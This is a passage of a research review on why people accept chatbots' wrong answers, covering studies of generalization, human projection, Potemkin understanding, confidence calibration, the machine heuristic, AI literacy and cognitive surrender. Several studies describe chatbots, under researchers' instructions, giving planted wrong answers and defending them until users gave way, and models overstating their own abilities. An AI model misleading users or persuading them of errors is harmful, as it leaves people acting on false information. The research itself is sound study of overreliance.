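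All five models dated from 2024, and a developer that trains for warmth and accuracy together might avoid the problem. The researchers tested only the models, not their users. But the result means that friendliness can increase the number of errors people accept in a second way, by making the chatbot wrong more often, and the two effects combine. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong and a user accepts half of the wrong ones, or 10. If warmth training raises the number of wrong answers to 27, the same user accepts 13 or 14 without becoming more trusting. If the friendly style also raises the acceptance rate to 67%, as Yazan and colleagues' estimate would imply, the total is about 18.

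The increase from 10 to 13 or 14 does not depend on what the user believes about chatbots. A user who is certain that the system understands nothing, and who checks its answers as often as before, would still accept more errors because there are more of them. Errors that confirm a user's own false belief may also be harder to catch, since the user has little reason to look for a mistake in an answer they already think is right.

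## What do people infer when a chatbot seems to understand, and is the inference sound?

A teacher who watches a student solve a differential equation does not usually check whether the student can add fractions. People who can do the first can nearly always do the second, so success at the harder task is good evidence of success at the easier one. People who make the same inference about a chatbot may stop checking its work on easier tasks.

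A belief that chatbots understand could most plausibly lead people to accept wrong answers by making them assume that if a chatbot can answer hard questions, it can also answer easy ones. The correlation between attributed intelligence and advice-taking could mean only that some people think well of chatbots in general, but this assumption would explain why they trust a particular answer on a topic where they have never tested the chatbot. It also predicts that they will go wrong on questions that look easy to a person but are hard for the model.

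### Measuring what people infer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these inferences, which they named the human generalization function, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed people a question and asked how likely an unnamed language model was to answer it correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and covered subjects such as law, chemistry and logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 examples.

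If b(x) is a person's estimate that the model will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′) is the estimate after seeing its answer to question x′, the inference is the difference between them:

Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x).

For most randomly chosen pairs, Δ was zero. People did not think, for example, that knowing about a television sitcom had any bearing on arithmetic. To find pairs that did change people's beliefs, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and used more of those in the next stage. On a separate set of 492 pairs, BERT ranked a pair that changed beliefs above one that did not about 81% of the time, so people generalize in fairly consistent ways. BERT also predicted that a wrong answer was more likely to change beliefs than a right one (46% against 32%).

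These inferences can make a stronger model more harmful than a weaker one. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. For a less extreme example with invented numbers, suppose a student has 100 questions of each type.

| Questions (100 of each) | Weaker model gets right | Stronger model gets right |
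|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 95 | 98 |
| Single-variable calculus | 20 | 70 |
| Multivariable calculus | 10 | 95 |

The student tries each model on one multivariable problem. The weaker model fails, so the student uses it only for arithmetic and gets 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones. The stronger model succeeds, so the student uses it for everything and gets 263 right answers and 37 wrong ones.

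Suppose a right answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts c points. A student would score 95 − 5c points with the weaker model and 263 − 37c with the stronger one. If c is 1, the stronger model gives the higher score, 226 to 90. If c is 10, it gives the lower score, −107 to 45, even though it is better at every topic. Even then, the stronger model would be the better choice for a student who knew not to use it for single-variable calculus, because its other answers would include 193 right and 7 wrong, for 123 points.

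Vafa and colleagues looked for this reversal in eight real models. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe about each model's answers, then scored how well those beliefs matched the facts. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. The second weighting suits someone who would use a model only if at least 99% sure of its answer.

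The theoretical argument is sound, but this reversal is weak evidence for it. At a weight of 99, the score is almost exactly one minus people's average confidence in a model's wrong answers. People would therefore have had about 62% confidence in GPT-4's mistakes and 61% in Alpaca's. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions. The score also doesn't reflect how many mistakes a model makes, and GPT-4 made fewer. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to anticipate than those of a much weaker model.

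Economic theory gives another reason not to judge a model by its overall accuracy. In *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, Bryan and Gans (2026) argue that an AI system's value depends on how its predictions combine with human checking and other information, and that training it for the highest overall accuracy is therefore generally not best.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people generalize this way because of "human projection", the tendency to assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. People who assume this will treat success on a hard problem as strong evidence of ability and failure on an easy one as strong evidence of its absence, inferences that work well when judging students.

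To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools and measured how many people got each one wrong. People answered 67% of the problems correctly on average, while ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 82%. ChatGPT's success did not correlate with how hard people found a problem. The researchers then paid 911 other people to predict ChatGPT's performance accurately.

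Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. They overestimated its performance on problems that people do well on and underestimated it on problems that people do badly on. A separate group predicted how a random person would perform, and the most optimistic tenth of that group gave very similar estimates at each level of difficulty. Participants seem to have treated ChatGPT much like a person who is very good at mathematics.

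Next, participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and revised their estimate for another. Based on the published coefficients, success on a problem that 87% of people fail raised the estimate by about 13 percentage points more than success on one that 7% fail. Failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

This experiment did not test whether seeing an AI solve a hard problem makes people trust it on easy ones, because the second problem was always hard. Dreyfuss and Raux chose hard problems because participants were already almost certain that ChatGPT could solve the easy ones. That certainty is itself a risk, because it can lead people to trust a chatbot to add up a bill even if they have never seen it solve an equation.

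### Morgan and the black box

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux varied how humanlike the AI seemed. For each of 60 math problems, 117 people chose between an AI and a randomly chosen human, then saw whether the answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the easy half of the problems and 23% of the hard half, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to choose the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones.

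Some participants saw an AI called Morgan, which had a humanlike logo and typed out a sample answer on the screen. The others saw a "black box" described without reference to humans. At the end, everyone decided who should solve 10 more problems of each kind. In the Morgan group, 34% gave all the problems to the AI, compared with 15% in the black box group. The Morgan group was also less likely to make the best choice (55%, compared with 73%).

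Participants' beliefs fit the idea that a humanlike presentation encourages people to generalize too broadly. In the Morgan group, people who thought the AI was good at one kind of problem tended to think it was good at the other. In the black box group, the two beliefs were unrelated by the end. This is the closest evidence so far linking humanlike design to a mistaken inference about ability. But Dreyfuss and Raux assumed that the name and logo made the AI seem more like a human mind, and did not test whether participants thought Morgan understood mathematics.

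Calling something a black box may also make people wary of it for other reasons. The label lowered participants' expectations of the AI, but the difference in choices remained after the researchers adjusted for their initial expectations. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box group also gave everything to the AI less often, but did not make the best choice more often. The researchers think many of those participants misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labeled the two kinds "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

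The mistake also lost few right answers. Giving the AI all 20 problems would produce 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. Refusing to use the AI would have been worse than overusing it in this experiment, because giving humans all 20 problems would produce only 10.1.

### When a strange mistake puts people off

The same habit can lead people to reject a good chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matched each question to answers that people had already checked, so when it failed, it usually gave a sound answer to a different question. One user who asked which car seat to buy got advice on where to install one. Another, who asked the same thing in different words, got advice on brands of baby food.

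Neither answer was helpful, but the first is a mistake a person might make. The researchers collected five such pairs of real conversations, which other parents had rated equally unhelpful. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two bad ones, and varied only whether the bad answers were the kind a person might reasonably give.

Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than those who saw the reasonable ones. When offered a link to the chatbot or a list of articles, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% asked Dewey a question, compared with 3.3% of the other group. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so this difference is less certain than the others.

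The baby food answer would suggest confusion or carelessness in a human adviser. But Dewey, which users rated highly overall, gave it only because the software had matched two pieces of text in a way that no person would. People who thought of Dewey as a poor listener were wrong about the cause of the mistake, and some lost a useful service as a result. Human projection therefore predicts overreliance after an impressive answer but too little trust after a silly one.

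Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias. Most users know very little about how an AI system works, and what people find difficult is a reasonable first guess about what will be hard for it. Someone who ignored human difficulty and judged each type of task separately would make fewer systematic mistakes but would need far more experience to learn anything. How good the guess is depends on how closely a given model's difficulties resemble those of people.

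### How long the first guess lasts

A reasonable first guess about what an AI can do does little harm if people correct it quickly, but in an older study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to go together and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes research in which people tended to decide that a language model either can or cannot do something, and made little allowance for tasks it does well only some of the time.

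Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked these beliefs as 240 people used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The researchers set the AI's accuracy separately for each task. Each additional 10 points in people's estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task predicted an additional 3 to 4 points at the start of the next. Within a task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, requires. Participants with higher estimates were more likely to accept the AI's output, a link between belief and reliance that Vafa and colleagues' survey could not show.

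Biswas and colleagues think a rational user would form a new opinion of a chatbot for each new task. That is too strict, because a system that is good at grammar may well be better than average at travel planning too, so carrying over a third of one's opinion could be sensible. Slow correction within a task is harder to defend, because someone who starts with too high an opinion of a chatbot's travel advice will accept more bad itineraries before lowering that opinion.

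### Correct definitions, failed applications

An exam question tests only a small part of what a student knows, but teachers can rely on it because students misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the second line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define a haiku incorrectly and make the same mistake in every haiku. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that such questions are a valid test of a language model only if it misunderstands concepts in the same ways as people. A model has "Potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it correctly answers questions that only a person who understood the concept could get right, but still misapplies the concept.

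Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time to edit an example as asked. They also misjudged whether something was an example of the concept about 28% of the time, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. (The paper reports this as a rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.) In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

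One objection is that students also memorize definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a harder test that required several correct judgments about examples as well as a correct definition, but models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. The researchers did not give the same tasks to people, and instead argue from examples that a person who understood the concept would not make these mistakes. Human scores would have been more convincing.

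All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones are much better, so these failure rates should not be applied to the chatbots of late 2026. But the argument about evidence does not depend on the rates. A clear explanation is a good sign that a person can use an idea, because few people can explain what they can't use. To find out whether a chatbot can apply an idea, however, one has to look at how it applies it.

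### What the model knows and what users think it knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people are poor at spotting a model's wrong answers by reading them. They showed participants questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these ratings with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users do not normally see.

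The researchers measured how often each kind of confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right answer 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Under the usual assumptions, these results correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1 for the models and about 0.3 for participants. The models therefore contained information about their own errors that their explanations did not convey.

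On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This is partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time and PaLM 2 only 50%. Someone used to a higher success rate would overestimate the models here even if they judged the models' accuracy on ordinary questions well.

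In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants saw long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words), or a bare answer with a statement of how sure the model was. On the test described above, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare answers. A person usually needs effort and some knowledge of the subject to write a long explanation, but a language model can produce one as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

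Most participants knew too little about the subjects to do better than the models. They chose the model's answer on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Rejecting more answers would not have helped them unless they learned which ones to reject. Steyvers and colleagues found that wording that reflected the model's internal confidence helped people judge the answers more accurately but did not improve the answers they chose.

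Models also misjudge their own abilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models overestimated their ability to solve tasks and remained overconfident after repeated failures, though some, particularly Claude models, became much less so. A chatbot that accurately reported its own confidence would therefore still mislead people on some hard questions, where they most need a warning.

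### Do language models understand?

These failures show that people's inferences can go wrong, but not that the belief behind them is false. Researchers disagree about whether language models understand anything, partly because they define understanding differently. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Mitchell and Krakauer define it as causal knowledge about concepts, held as mental models of the world and the self. By that definition, a system could answer well without understanding if it lacked an adequate internal model of the subject.

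Skeptics think language models, which learn statistical patterns in text, are in this position. Potemkin understanding is some of their better evidence, since a system that can define a rhyme scheme but then fails to use it seems not to connect the definition with anything. The usual reply is that the failure may have another cause. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, its use on a particular occasion. In a well-known example, some models had difficulty counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Models receive words in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", not directly as individual letters, so the failure had more to do with their input than with their reasoning.

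The distinction can also be abused, because a defender could use it to explain away any failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading human tendencies too readily into a model's output. It also warns against dismissing an ability because the model achieves it in an unfamiliar way, or holding the model to a standard that people would not meet either. A fair comparison would give the model the same instructions and practice that human participants get.

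Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that studies of models' internal workings make it increasingly hard to maintain that models merely imitate patterns in language. They think some of the internal organization found so far could support a kind of understanding. But they also find that models, unlike people, use many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel, and they would compare model and human understanding rather than ask whether models understand.

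This last position best fits the evidence on uneven performance. If a model solves one problem with a general method and a similar one with a narrow shortcut, it could deserve some credit for understanding the subject and still fail where a person with the same apparent knowledge would succeed. A user who says the chatbot understands calculus might be partly right, but would still be wrong to infer that it can solve easier problems.

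Reliability is a separate matter from understanding, since a pocket calculator understands nothing and is almost never wrong about arithmetic. Settling the philosophical dispute over whether chatbots understand would not tell a user how often a chatbot's answers about drug doses are correct. To decide whether to rely on those answers, the user needs the chatbot's success rate on similar questions and some way to recognize the wrong ones.

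### Trusting a better but still uneven model

Models have become much more accurate since most of these experiments, but users can easily misjudge how much that helps with their own work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that people cannot directly observe how much a larger model improves performance on a given task, and often guess from limited experience. Someone who hears that a new model is more powerful may expect it to be better at everything by a similar amount. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), a model's performance can still depend on the format of the prompt, the length of the text it has to work with and restrictions on its output. Two requests that seem equally easy to a user can therefore get answers of different quality.

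Checking answers also becomes less rewarding as a chatbot gets more accurate. Suppose each check takes three minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, a user has to check five answers on average to find an error, which takes 15 minutes. If it is right 98% of the time, the user has to check 50, which takes two and a half hours. That much checking is a poor use of time for restaurant recommendations but may still be worthwhile for drug doses.

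A user who stops checking may still accept fewer errors if the chatbot is more accurate. Someone who catches half of the first chatbot's mistakes accepts 10 wrong answers in every 100, while someone who catches none of the second's accepts 2. This advantage disappears if the second chatbot's accuracy leads people to ask it five times as many questions, or to use it for decisions in which mistakes do far more harm.

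People may also lose the ability to catch the errors that remain. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who leave their thinking to AI can lose the skill and motivation to solve problems themselves, and with them the ability to judge how far to trust it. They compare this with calculators, which made people slower at mental arithmetic but did little harm, because calculators are highly reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. Chatbots are less reliable and could affect writing, reasoning and judgment together.

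When errors are rare, people also learn little about where to expect them. A user who checks every tenth answer from the chatbot that is right 98% of the time will check 50 of the first 500 answers and find about one error. That is good evidence that the chatbot is usually right, but one error is too few to show which kinds of question it gets wrong.

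## Do people overrely without believing that the chatbot understands?

Someone might accept a chatbot's wrong answer because they think it is usually right, because they doubt they could do better themselves, or because a mistake would matter little to them. Ibrahim and colleagues list all of these as influences on reliance. They add that even people with no tendency to trust can overrely when they lack the time or attention a task requires. Believing that a chatbot understands mainly affects how often someone expects it to be right, so people without that belief can still overrely for many other reasons.

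As a rough estimate from the population quiz, someone who rated ChatGPT's intelligence at only 9 out of 100, 50 points below the average, would still have switched to its answer in about 43% of conflicts. This assumes that the link between attributed intelligence and switching is a straight line. About half of the answers they switched to would have been wrong. So people in that quiz probably didn't need to believe that ChatGPT understands to overrely on it. But most of them knew so little about the countries that even someone with a low opinion of ChatGPT lost nothing by replacing their own guess with its guess.

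### Trusting machines because they are machines

In 2008 the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that people assume whatever comes from a machine is objective and free of human bias, a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic. On this account, people trust a chatbot because they think it has no moods, opinions or motives. *Machine heuristic* (2024) presents a seven-item scale that measures how strongly a person holds this assumption. It also presents six groups of labels that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

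Seeing a machine as "expert" overlaps with attributing intelligence to it, while seeing it as "fair" or "rigid" doesn't require attributing a mind to it. The machine heuristic therefore conflicts more with believing that a chatbot has feelings than with believing that it has knowledge. This would fit the population quiz results, where the two beliefs had opposite relationships with switching, though the researchers did not measure the heuristic.

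Recent studies link the heuristic to trust. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 US adults misinformation warnings from either a human or an AI fact-checker. Participants trusted the fact-checker more when the interface triggered positive assumptions about machines. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), a study of content moderation, found that people who distrust other humans tend to be more positive toward machines. People have reason to worry about political bias in both settings, so a machine's supposed neutrality may matter more there than in a question about medicine.

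Simply learning that a source is a machine may no longer make much difference. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) compared human and AI agents and found a difference only among participants who held the machine heuristic strongly, and only in an analysis they ran afterward. They argue that people now notice whether a source is human or AI but don't consistently prefer either. This fits Jones and colleagues' experiment, in which human advisers were about as persuasive when participants mistook them for an AI. The heuristic may still exist, though, because people could trust an AI for its objectivity and trust a human just as much for other reasons.

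The experiment with Morgan and the "black box" is harder to reconcile with the machine heuristic, because people were less likely to give every problem to the AI when Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a machine. The heuristic may still lead some people to accept wrong answers from chatbots, but the studies that measured it examined only trust and other opinions of the source.

### Knowing little about AI

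In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI are generally more willing to use it. In four polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would market AI products to customers who know more about AI.

Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions instead of asking people how much they thought they knew. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on average, for each standard deviation increase in test score. The figures are approximate because they come from rounded coefficients.

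| Participants | What they reported | Difference with higher AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for writing assignments (1 to 5) | −0.2 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1 to 5) | −0.2 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.5 |
| 1,000 online participants | General attitude toward AI products (1 to 7) | −0.1 |
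| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.2 |

The differences are consistent in direction, but most are small. Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries and found more favorable attitudes to AI where AI expertise was scarcer. That comparison is less informative about ordinary users, because expertise was measured using indicators such as job titles and programming activity.

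Tully and colleagues think people who know less about how AI works are more receptive to it because it seems more magical to them. Participants with lower literacy agreed more, for example, that AI seems like wizardry or seems to conjure answers out of thin air. In the sample of 1,006 US adults, these impressions accounted for between a tenth and a third of the link between literacy and receptivity, so most of the link had some other source.

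People can be keen to use AI without thinking especially highly of its abilities. To test whether people who know little about AI overestimate what it can do, Tully and colleagues asked the 1,000 online participants how capable it was of seven tasks, from recommending a gift to piloting a plane. Those with lower AI literacy rated it as slightly less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. The link between low literacy and receptivity to AI grew stronger after adjusting for both beliefs.

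That result doesn't rule out a role for mind perception. According to Tully and colleagues, AI seems magical because it does things that appear to require human qualities. Someone who doesn't know about pattern matching may see AI predict which jokes people will find funny and conclude that it has a sense of humor. If so, low AI literacy makes people more receptive to AI partly by leading them to see a mind in it. But Tully and colleagues tested their account with ratings of magic and awe, not of whether AI has humor, beliefs or feelings.

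The type of task also matters. In their last study, Tully and colleagues gave some people tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and others related tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's facts and sources. People with lower AI literacy were more willing to leave the first kind of task to AI, but less willing to leave the second kind to it. Many of the errors that researchers plant in chatbots' answers are factual, so low AI literacy might not make people more receptive to AI on the kinds of questions used in overreliance studies.

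Tully and colleagues did not test whether anyone accepted a wrong answer. A student who is happy to have a chatbot write a poem about Venice might still check a date in a history report. But someone who has never heard that chatbots invent sources may see no reason to check one.

### Letting the chatbot do the thinking

People may also accept an answer to avoid working it out themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, as when using a calculator.

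Their three experiments used seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

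In the first experiment, 359 people worked in a laboratory, a third of them without a chatbot. In the third, 450 people worked online. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they were right. Everyone in that experiment also answered one question without the chatbot, which provides the comparison in the table.

| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Followed a wrong answer after consulting AI |
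|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% | 80% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% | 80% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% | 58% |

The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. In the first experiment, access to a chatbot that was wrong lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. Participants consulted it on only 53% of those questions, so consulting it lowered accuracy by about 27 points, assuming access had no effect when they didn't consult it. That implies people would have avoided roughly a third of the wrong answers they took from the AI if they hadn't consulted it. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though it was wrong about half the time.

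Shaw and Nave infer surrender from people's final answers. They would therefore also count it as surrender if someone thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at the wrong answer of 10 cents, and then saw the AI agree. Their experiments clearly show that people accepted the AI's errors, but not how much they thought before doing so.

Differences between people give some support to the idea that effort matters. Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, their odds of following it instead of finding the right answer were roughly half as high for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition. The odds were less than half as high for people who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They were more than four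 times as high for people with higher trust in AI.

These associations have other possible explanations. People who are good at puzzles can spot a wrong answer because they know the right one, even if they are just as inclined to surrender as others. Shaw and Nave also measured trust after the puzzles, so noticing the AI's mistakes could have lowered participants' trust, as it did in Yazan and colleagues' study.

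In the second experiment, with 485 people, participants limited to 30 seconds per question consulted the AI slightly less often than the others (50% versus 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% versus 75%). If people consult a chatbot to save effort, the time limit should have made them consult it more. But typing a question and reading a reply also take time, so the chatbot may not have saved much time under that limit.

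The reward and feedback had a larger effect. The published rates imply that signal-detection sensitivity (d′) among people who consulted the AI rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. Participants could therefore have caught many more errors than they usually did. Part of the improvement may have come from trying harder, but feedback also taught people that this chatbot was often wrong. Shaw and Nave always provided the two together, which makes their effects impossible to separate.

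Even among people with a reason to be careful, accuracy fell from 64% when they worked alone to 46% when the AI was wrong. Among those with no reward or feedback, it fell from 42% to 31%. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that motivation removed the harm. Laziness therefore doesn't fully explain overreliance either, since a plausible explanation from a chatbot can apparently mislead someone who is trying to get the answer right.

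### What overreliance looks like on the screen

People's work habits might also lead them to accept errors, whatever they think of the chatbot. Liu and colleagues recorded their 77 participants' clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. They then looked for sequences of actions, 10 to 60 seconds long, that were associated with how much the planted misinformation influenced participants' finished work.

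| Task | People who overrelied more | People who overrelied less |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Copied and pasted one to three times a minute, and sometimes edited the text |
| Summarizing an article, planning a trip | Did not show a distinct reading phase | Read the task page closely near the start |
| Ranking survival items | Returned to the chatbot's reply for each item | Read the reply, then ranked the items on their own |
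| Summarizing an article | Scrolled quickly to an obvious place and pasted a long block | Moved to particular words and changed them |
| Ranking survival items | Paused, then typed follow-up questions to the chatbot | Did not show this pattern |

Some of these patterns are almost the same thing as overreliance. A person who pastes a paragraph with a false admission price and doesn't edit it has accepted the error. Counting pastes could help software detect overreliance as it happens, but it doesn't explain why people paste without reading. Early reading of the task is more informative because it can come before any wrong answer. One participant who overrelied little had "a rough outline in my mind" before using the chatbot. Still, people who read carefully may be more motivated or already know more about the topic, and either could reduce overreliance by itself.

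The follow-up questions came from the survival quiz, in which people ranked 15 items by usefulness on the moon or in a desert. Experts rank matches last on the moon because there is no air for them to burn in. Liu and colleagues had the chatbot rank them third and defend its answers if anyone objected. One participant in this group asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another explained their disagreement to the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". Lack of effort is a poor explanation for these cases, since both participants questioned what the chatbot told them.

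Participants' comments suggest that people can overrely on a chatbot without having a high opinion of it. One person who overrelied a lot wrote only that it "seemed to provide somewhat accurate answers". Another, who overrelied little, asked it about conditions on the moon and how each item might help, then used the answers to make their own ranking instead of asking for a finished one. This person must have thought the chatbot knew something about the moon.

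The evidence for each pattern is thin. The pattern of asking follow-up questions came from nine people, and the pattern of returning to the chatbot for each item came from seven. Liu and colleagues' software initially found 154 groups of similar sequences. Of these, 54 passed their checks, and 18 of those were associated with high or low overreliance. The time limits may also have encouraged frequent pasting.

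### What a fair comparison would need

Tully and colleagues, Shaw and Nave, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how intelligent people thought the chatbot was, so their results cannot show whether literacy, effort or working habits predict overreliance better than that belief does. The population quiz comes closest to a direct comparison. It measured one habit, using voice assistants, which predicted switching almost as well as the belief did.

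Comparing effect sizes across these studies is unreliable. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, one standard deviation more trust in AI multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. In the population quiz, one standard deviation more attributed intelligence multiplied the odds of switching answers by only about 1.4. But the quiz counted switches to right and wrong answers together, and its questions were much harder to reason about than a puzzle. Trust is also more closely related to following an AI's answer than a belief about its intelligence is, and Shaw and Nave measured trust only after people had seen the AI's answers.

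A fair comparison would measure every predictor in the same people before they saw any advice, preferably days before, so that the measures did not influence their behavior. The predictors should include attributed intelligence and experience, the machine heuristic, AI literacy, need for cognition, knowledge of the subject, and how accurate people expect the chatbot to be. Everyone would then answer the same questions, first alone and then with the same mixture of right and wrong answers from a chatbot. Researchers would need about 1,000 people to distinguish a predictor that correlates at 0.3 with accepting errors from one that correlates at 0.2.

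The scales should also be about equally reliable, because a long, reliable scale can predict better than a short, noisy one even if what it measures matters no more. Trust should be treated separately. If believing that a chatbot understands leads people to trust it, and trust leads them to accept errors, adjusting for trust would make the belief look irrelevant even though it caused the trust.

The same data could show whether the belief is necessary for overreliance, not just whether it is the best predictor. Researchers could count how often people who credited the chatbot with almost no intelligence gave up their own right answers for its wrong ones. If they almost never did, the belief might be necessary after all, at least when people have something to lose by switching. If they did so only a little less often than average, changing what people believe could prevent only a small share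 of the errors they accept.

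## Do these beliefs lead to harm in personal advice and long-term use?

The questions in a population quiz have correct answers, and a wrong answer has almost no consequences for the participant. People also ask chatbots whether to leave a partner, or talk to one every day for months, and some act on its replies. In the quiz, people who believed ChatGPT had more feelings took less of its advice, but the same belief may make people more willing to take a chatbot's advice about a breakup.

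Long-term use can also cause a kind of harm that a quiz cannot measure. A conversation can leave a person believing something false, such as that their neighbors are spying on them. A person can also become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, needing it to cope with ordinary life and feeling distress without it. Someone may depend on a chatbot that never misleads them, or pick up a dangerous error from one they hardly care about. Only the false belief counts as overreliance in the usual sense, so it matters which harm a study measured.

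### Advice that seems to need feelings

Before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as dating advice. Making an algorithm seem more capable of humanlike emotion made people more willing to use it for such tasks. If the same is true of chatbots, the belief that a chatbot can feel should influence people's use of it more for personal advice than for factual questions.

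Lee and Hahn's experiment with the chatbot Allen gives this idea some support. After people described a stressful event, Allen gave relationship advice to 48 and sympathy and encouragement to 47. Another 42 people only answered its questions. Lee and Hahn asked directly about Allen's mind and also used an indirect measure, based on a cartoon in which Allen receives a disappointing gift and tells a white lie. Among people who did not attribute a mind to Allen on the indirect measure, sympathy made its messages seem less effective, but advice did not. People may therefore accept information from a chatbot they consider mindless but find its comfort unconvincing.

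For moral advice, other beliefs may matter. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) had 758 people read moral dilemmas and imagine asking a chatbot for help. People who saw chatbots as more autonomous and intentional also thought them more capable of moral judgment, as did those who found them more intelligent or more likeable. Liew and colleagues left the belief that chatbots have experiences out of their model because people credit such systems with so little experience. They asked all the questions in one survey, so the results don't show which opinion came first.

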